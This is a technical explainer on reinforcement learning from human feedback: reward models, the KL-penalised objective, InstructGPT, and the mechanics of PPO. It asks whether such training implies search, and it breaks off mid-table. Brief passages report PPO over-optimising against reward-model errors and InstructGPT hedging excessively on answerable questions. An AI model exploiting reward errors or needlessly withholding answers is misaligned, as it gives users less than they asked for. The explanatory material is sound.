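# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what PPO does, and whether it implies search

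## What is RLHF, and what could "search" mean in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. In the classic version, that algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). OpenAI used this version in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

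Reinforcement learning is also used to train programs that play chess and Go by looking many moves ahead, so people might guess that a chatbot trained with it plans its answers, or that its training explores a tree of possible answers. Whether they are right depends on what "planning" and "search" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one way.

### From predicting text to producing preferred answers

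A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

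Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $T$ is the length of the response. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the tokens of a very large body of text as probable as possible. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem with this an objective mismatch. Developers train the network to capture the statistics of text, but a user wants something else, such as a funny reply, and nobody can write "funny" as a formula to optimise.

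RLHF addresses the mismatch in three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes them for InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. In the third, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to raise the scores. A KL penalty limited how far the model drifted from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, by deducting more as their probabilities moved apart.

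Before RLHF was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, without showing them the game score or any other built-in reward. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from these choices while the agent trained on that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Instead of PPO, the team used two earlier algorithms, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. Both are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how much better than expected they turned out. The team chose these methods because the learned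 reward keeps changing while people are still labelling, and policy-gradient methods had worked with changing rewards before.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using PPO and a KL penalty. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text. With only 5,000 such choices, people preferred the tuned model's output to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. The model trained to summarise, however, mostly copied whole sentences from the source even after 60,000 labels, perhaps because labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

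In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept most of the method, but used larger models and took much more care over the labelling. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training. InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind, and labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

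The learned reward changed over time in a way that matters for planning. In the Atari and robotics work, it scored individual moments, and a clip's score was the sum over its moments. The language work gave each finished text a single score.

### One decision per token, or one per response

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives each action a probability in each state.

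Chaudhari and colleagues show that text generation fits this scheme easily. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which gives every possible next token a probability. The transition appends the chosen token to the text. If the prompt is "Name a river in France" and the response so far is "The", then drawing "Loire" always makes the response "The Loire".

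The states are easy to describe, but there are far too many to visit them all. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations 24 tokens long, which makes roughly $10^{113}$ possible continuations of a single excerpt. The simple transition rule holds only within one reply, because a user's response or a tool's output adds text that the policy did not write.

Stiennon and colleagues treated each token as a time step, but their reward model scored only the entire summary, after the last token. They did not discount that score for delay, so it counted in full even for the first token.

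We can also describe this process as a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the policy sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training setup as a bandit environment. In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) explains that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit when actions have no effect on the next state. He also traces the framing to earlier work on machine translation, in which the system produced a full sentence as one action and got feedback on it.

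In the bandit framing, the whole response is a single action, so there is no sequence of decisions to plan. Planning matters in a sequential problem because each action changes which choices will be available later, so a good action may pay off only several steps on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a related reason for the framing's appeal, which is that the environment's dynamics are deterministic and so don't need to be explored. Choosing well can still be hard, because there are about $10^{113}$ possible actions. A program might sample many complete responses and compare them, but that would be a search among finished responses rather than over a sequence of decisions.

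Both descriptions apply within the same training runs. Ouyang and colleagues describe a "bandit environment" but also apply a KL penalty at every token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes that people fit the reward as if for a bandit, while the value function (a prediction of the reward still to come) and the optimisation work token by token. In code, the two views differ mostly in how they assign credit within a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO with a learned value network, the standard example of the token-level view, gives each token its own advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the value network predicted. Bandit-style algorithms compute one number for the whole response and copy it to every token.

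*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the bandit view, in which a policy maps prompts straight to sentences, fails to capture how a language model generates text one token at a time. This is a fair point about description, and it matters for assigning credit, but it does not change what the model can do. By the product formula above, a policy over tokens is also a policy over whole responses, with the same probability for each response. The choice of framing therefore cannot settle whether a trained model looks ahead. The bandit framing leaves open how the network arrives at its response, and the token-level framing treats the response as a sequence of decisions without requiring the network to consider later tokens when it chooses the current one.

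### What counts as planning

In reinforcement learning, a "model" normally means a model of the environment, which *RL-Book Ch8*, a set of study notes, describes as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Model-based methods plan with such a model, while model-free methods learn from experience without one. These terms are confusing in RLHF because the language model serves as the policy, and the reward model predicts a human judgement of a finished text, not what text comes next. Within a single reply, the next state is always the current text with the chosen token appended, so a planner would have an exact transition rule, which few planners in robotics have. But a method is model-based only if it uses the model to work out what actions would lead to.

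Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define planning broadly, as any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy for acting in it. The lecture slides *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reproduce this definition. The computation may finish long before an agent uses the policy in a given situation. Kang, in lecture slides from Seoul National University, adds that reinforcement learning concentrates on state-space planning, a search through the possible states for an optimal policy or a path to a goal.

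Taken literally, the broad definition of planning arguably covers RLHF. The appending rule and the reward model together predict what any response will lead to, the responses sampled in training resemble simulated experience, and PPO uses them to improve a policy. But RLHF could fit this definition whether or not the finished model considers alternatives when a user asks it a question.

That requires a narrower sense of planning, which the textbook tradition calls decision-time planning. It means choosing an action by forming possible future courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. *Decision Time vs Background Planning*, another set of study notes, contrasts this with background planning, which does its work in advance so that acting is a quick look-up. Decision-time planning runs afresh at each step and suits cases where the response can wait. A good action alone is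 not evidence of decision-time planning, since a policy can store a good reaction to a familiar situation.

Tree search is one way to plan at decision time. It explores continuations that branch from shared beginnings and uses their evaluations to choose among the branches. Suppose a response can open with "Yes" or "No". A program extends each opening in two ways and has the reward model score the four results: 0.2 and 0.9 after "Yes", 0.5 and 0.6 after "No". The program gives each opening the best score among its extensions, 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.6 for "No", and picks "Yes", even if the network on its own gave "No" the higher probability. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a version that runs more of its simulations on branches that look promising.

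Best-of-n is a simpler procedure in which a program samples n complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. It also compares alternatives, so it counts as search in a loose sense. It is not tree search, because the program samples the responses independently and scores them only once they are finished, without using the scores to choose which unfinished branch to extend.

### Four senses of search

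Arguments about whether RLHF involves search run together four different activities:

1. Adjusting weights during training. Each update moves the network from one setting of its weights towards another that should score better, and in this sense Ziegler and colleagues searched a space with 774 million dimensions, guided by two million sampled responses.
2. Explicit search during training. Program code around the network builds a tree of alternatives, and the network learns from the outcome, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which trained its network to match the move choices of MCTS.
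3. Explicit search at inference. Code around the finished network compares alternatives before returning an answer; Rafailov and colleagues, for example, improved the output of a preference-trained model with beam search, which keeps several partial responses in play and drops the less probable ones.
4. Learned search. The network itself has acquired a search-like computation, in its activations or in the text it writes, as when a model writes out one attempt at a puzzle, marks it as a failure and goes back to try another.

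None of these kinds of search implies another. A developer can train a network without tree search and add it when the model goes into service, or train with tree search and then release the network alone. The training code shows whether it builds trees, and the code that serves the model shows whether it compares several continuations before replying. Learned search doesn't appear in either, so researchers have to look for it in what the network computes and what it writes.

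## How are human comparisons turned into a training signal?

PPO needs a score for every response the policy samples during training, and people are too slow to provide those scores. RLHF therefore collects human judgements in advance and uses them to train a reward model, which can score as many responses as PPO produces.

### From choices to scores

Stiennon and colleagues showed a labeller a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. The summaries came from sources including the current policy, the model before reinforcement learning, and the person who had written the post. Each judgement gives one training example with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

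A ranking gives several comparisons at once. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got between 6 and 36 pairs from each ranking of four to nine responses, before dropping ties. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in different pairs. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together. This also took less compute, because the network had to process each response only once.

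The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model turns the text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and its last layer, the unembedding layer, turns that vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with a scalar head, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds the results to give a single number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues started the head with random weights and took the rest of the network from their supervised model. Before training on human comparisons, the network therefore already has useful features of text, but its scores are arbitrary.

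To connect scores to choices, most RLHF work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, who used it for their video clips, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

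$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For one comparison, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

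Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Equal scores would have given a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.31, and the gradient on the score difference would have been almost three times as large, pushing the scores towards the opposite order.

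Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same result as 1.2 and 0.2. Developers therefore set the overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers had an average score of zero.

The model also assumes that all the responses to a prompt lie on one scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. The model can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A score gap also can't show why people were divided. A 73% preference might mean that everyone finds one answer slightly better, or that about three quarters of people strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the other.

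### One score for a finished response

Suppose the policy answers "Name a river in France" with "The Loire, which flows into the Mediterranean". The Loire flows into the Atlantic, so a labeller prefers another answer that gets this right, and a good reward model gives the wrong answer a lower score. But that score is one number for the whole answer, so it doesn't directly show whether the bad token was "Loire" or "Mediterranean". PPO has to divide the credit among the tokens by other means.

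The labellers compared only complete responses, so although the reward model can score an unfinished one, its training didn't determine what that score should mean. This matters for tree search, which has to decide which unfinished branches to extend. A search could use a different network that predicts the final score from a partial response, or it could complete every branch before scoring it, which would take many more samples.

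### The objective and its optimum

If the policy only had to maximise the reward model's score, the best policy would give the top-scoring response to each prompt every time. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

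The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence in the second is the average, over those responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

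We can work out exactly which policy maximises this objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in full. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

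The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

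The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

If a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the multipliers at $\beta = 1$ are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.98, gives the third row of the table.

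| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

C becomes the most probable response in both cases, but with $\beta = 1$ it only just overtakes A. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, which puts C well ahead. Always answering C would earn the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, so with $\beta = 1$ that policy scores −0.30 on the objective. The unchanged reference model scores 0.40, and the optimal policy scores 0.68.

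The optimal policy reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Language models give almost every response some probability, but with $\beta = 1$, a response a million times less probable than another under the reference model would still need a reward 13.8 points higher to become equally probable.

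For three responses, $Z$ is a sum of three numbers. For real text it is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. Developers can therefore write down the formula for the best policy without being able to compute its probabilities. (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to make $Z$ cancel out, which is the basis of their alternative to PPO, DPO.)

### The optimum as Bayesian inference

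Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before any evidence. It multiplies the prior by a likelihood, which measures how well each possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the result to get a posterior. In RLHF, the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The assumption that the output is good, as measured by the reward, serves as the evidence.

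A likelihood of this kind is a probability and can't exceed 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never above zero. Subtracting the same constant from every response's reward can satisfy this assumption without changing the optimum. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, subtracting 2 from each reward gives A, B and C likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the posterior is still 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37.

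On this reading, maximising the RLHF objective is a case of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting another distribution to minimise the KL divergence between them. The last line of the derivation shows this, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is the only part that training can change. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

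The posterior specifies how often each response should appear but not how a system should produce it. Korbak and colleagues treat this separation as the main advantage of their view. Variational inference approximates the posterior by changing the network's weights, while a sampling method filters the network's outputs without changing its weights.

In the three-response example, a program could match the target distribution exactly without any training. It would draw responses from the reference model, keeping A with probability 0.14, B with probability 0.37 and C always, until it kept one. The responses it kept would follow the posterior, and each would take about 3.7 draws on average. A policy that PPO had trained all the way to the same optimum would produce the same distribution with one draw per response. Only the program generates and rejects candidates for each question, but nobody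 could tell the two systems apart by their answers. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether a trained model searches.

Korbak and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward alone makes the model collapse onto its highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They object to this even for tasks where one good answer is enough, such as writing a summary, because a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and the single most probable output is often poor. They also say that Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises a related divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They infer that staying close to a target distribution explains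 RLHF's success better than maximising reward does.

This is a reasonable case for preferring one description of the objective, but that description has gaps. The team concedes that the description does not explain why reward in some RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also describes where training would end up if it converged, a condition that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states explicitly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a certain distance.

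For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. With that setting, a one-point lead in reward, which is the 73% preference from earlier, would multiply a response's odds over another by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The exactly optimal policy would almost always give one of the very highest-scoring responses possible. The team trained on 256,000 sampled responses, a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the finished policy was probably nowhere near that optimum.

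### InstructGPT as a worked case

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers, whom they screened for agreement with the researchers and for sensitivity to harmful content. The prompts for reward modelling came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API, with about a fifth from the labellers. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. The team told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

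The team trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict the labels better, but its training was less stable, and PPO would have needed far more compute.

Two training labellers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, and the rate was 77.3% in a separate group who had produced no training data. To test the reward model, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The reward model was about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller. But the team collected only one labeller's judgement for most comparisons, so the data rarely showed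 where labellers disagreed.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the far larger GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT added information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

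Training on preferences with PPO alone also made the model worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team reduced this decline by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to models trained this way. The extra updates add a term to the objective, so the simple formula for the optimum no longer holds exactly for these models.

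InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The team suspected that labellers had favoured hedged answers because they had instructions to reward humility about uncertain claims, and that the reward model had learned this preference. If so, the reward model was predicting the labellers' choices correctly, and PPO was optimising for their habit of favouring hedged answers as well as for their judgement.

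### How well reward models track human judgement

Newer reward models still fail to match human preferences fairly often. *DualEval* (2026) compared two of them with human votes between pairs of answers, leaving out ties, so guessing would score 50%. A publicly available reward model picked the answer that voters preferred in 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of maths pairs. The team's own proprietary model did so in 73.9% and 87.5%. The samples were small, and with 195 coding pairs, the public model's coding result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

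Part of the difficulty is that a single score has to combine several qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that reward models did well on harmlessness but struggled to capture every dimension of preference at once. It suggests that the training data may neglect some dimensions, or that current training methods may balance them badly.

Judging gets much easier when someone writes the criteria down. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a general-purpose language model judged pairs of answers using a rubric that described what a particular user wanted, and it agreed with human raters on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. An ordinary reward model has no such rubric and has to infer what people care about from past comparisons.

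Benchmark scores can make reward models look better than they are. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the first standard benchmark for reward models, uses new human-written prompts, while most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from popular tests. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* reports that accuracy predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling well, but is necessary and not sufficient for good performance in PPO.

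Best-of-n chooses among responses from a fixed model, so the reward model keeps scoring familiar kinds of text. PPO keeps changing the policy to produce more of whatever scores well, including responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This problem is known as over-optimisation.

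## What does PPO do with that signal, step by step?

The reward model returns one number for a finished response, and PPO uses that number to make a small change to every weight in the policy. Like other policy-gradient methods, it does this by working with the probability of the response, which changes when the weights do. It can't differentiate the score itself with respect to the weights, as ordinary neural network training would, because the policy draws its tokens at random, and a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the drawn text and its score unchanged.

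PPO adds a value network and a clipped objective to the basic policy gradient. The value network helps divide the credit for a score among the tokens. The clipped objective allows each batch of responses to be reused for several updates with less risk of wrecking the policy.

### The policy gradient

Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the policy's average reward on a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

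Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, so the gradient of $J$ is the sum of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all responses. No program could compute that sum, for the same reason that no program could compute $Z(x)$. The log-derivative trick turns it into something a program can estimate. The chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so we can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

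$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a handful of samples gives an unbiased estimate of it. And since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

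$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the direction in weight space that makes one sampled token more probable. The reward only multiplies these directions, so the program never differentiates the reward model. A human rating or a pass/fail test could replace it.

The gradient also has no term for the environment's transition rule. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the general case, in which the log-probability of a whole episode includes a term for the probability of each next state. Those terms don't depend on the policy's weights, so their gradient is zero. The method is model-free in this sense.

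Ronald Williams named the simplest algorithm of this kind REINFORCE in 1992. For one sampled response, it changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a baseline, a number to compare the reward with. The name is an acronym of sorts for the three factors: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility".

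We can try this on the earlier example, where responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the policy starts with an average reward of 0.4. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable number for each response, a logit, and gets its probabilities by exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The expected gradient on each logit then works out as the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

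| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reward minus average | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Expected gradient on the logit | −0.28 | +0.12 | +0.16 |

If we add these gradients to the logits, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, and the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.53. C beats the average by far more than B does, but its logit increases only slightly more because the policy produces C half as often. A response that never appears in the samples gets no update of its own. Once the average reward passes 1, B is worse than average, so updates start to lower its logit, and training without a penalty would keep making C more probable. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step, because the divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference model, but its effect grows as the two move apart.

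### Baselines and the value network

These gradients are averages, but a real update is computed from samples. Without a baseline, the program learns nothing from the 70% of draws that are A, because A's reward is zero. When it draws C, which happens 10% of the time, it pushes C's logit up by 1.8, more than ten times the expected amount.

Subtracting the average reward of 0.4 before multiplying makes the samples much less erratic. A draw of A now lowers A's logit, as it should, and the variance of the estimate (added up over the three logits) falls from about 0.65 to 0.32. The expected gradient stays the same, because the baseline's own contribution averages out to zero:

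$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores whose overall level is arbitrary, so some kind of baseline is close to essential. With rewards of 100, 101 and 102, the expected gradients in the table would be the same, but without a baseline, drawing the worst response would raise its logit by 30.

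The baseline can differ for each token in a response, as long as it depends only on what comes before that token. PPO uses $V(s_t)$, the value network's prediction of the reward still to come, where the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. The true advantage of a token is the average reward after choosing it minus the average reward before choosing it.

For the earlier answer "The Loire, which flows into the Mediterranean", a good value network might predict a reward of 0.8 after "flows into the" and 0.2 after "Mediterranean". Because of this drop, PPO attributes most of the answer's low reward to the word "Mediterranean".

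The program still has to decide how far to trust the value network. At one extreme, it could compare the prediction just before a token with the reward that the finished response actually got. At the other, it could compare that prediction with the one immediately after the token. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, provided a way to choose anything in between. It starts from the change in prediction at each step, the temporal-difference error:

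$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which RLHF almost always sets to 1. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from the current token onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no discounting and no KL penalty, and the value network predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 before the first, second and third tokens.

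| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the errors add up to the final reward minus the prediction, so the first token gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This estimate introduces no bias however poor the value network is, but it is noisy, because a token gets credit or blame for everything the policy wrote afterwards. With $\lambda = 0$, the second token gets the most credit because the prediction rose most after it. This estimate is much less noisy, but any mistake in the value network directly affects the policy's update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more samples will reduce noise,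 while a biased method can settle on a poor policy however many samples it gets.

A common setting for language models is $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives an error 100 tokens later a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The reward model's score therefore has almost no direct effect on the opening of a long answer. It affects those tokens mainly through the value network, which has to learn from other rollouts which openings tend to end well.

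The value network learns by regression. For each token, the program computes a target from the rewards that followed, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. PPO uses the predictions only to compute advantages and never to choose a token while the policy is writing. (Some researchers have used the value network to guide generation at inference, which is a separate procedure.)

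### The probability ratio and the clipped objective

Generating responses with a large model is slow, so developers want to use each batch for several updates. Strictly, a batch is valid only for the first update, because the policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, and after that update the batch comes from a slightly older policy.

Importance sampling corrects for the difference by reweighting. PPO weights each token by the probability ratio

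$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. A token that has become 1.5 times as probable counts 1.5 times as much. The simplest objective would be to maximise the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, but then the optimiser can keep gaining by pushing up the ratio of every token with a positive advantage, long after the batch has stopped being a fair sample of what the policy writes.

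An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises this average subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It requires a fairly elaborate calculation for each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

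The clip function lowers any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and raises any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ to $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows what happens to a single token.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises its probability |
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
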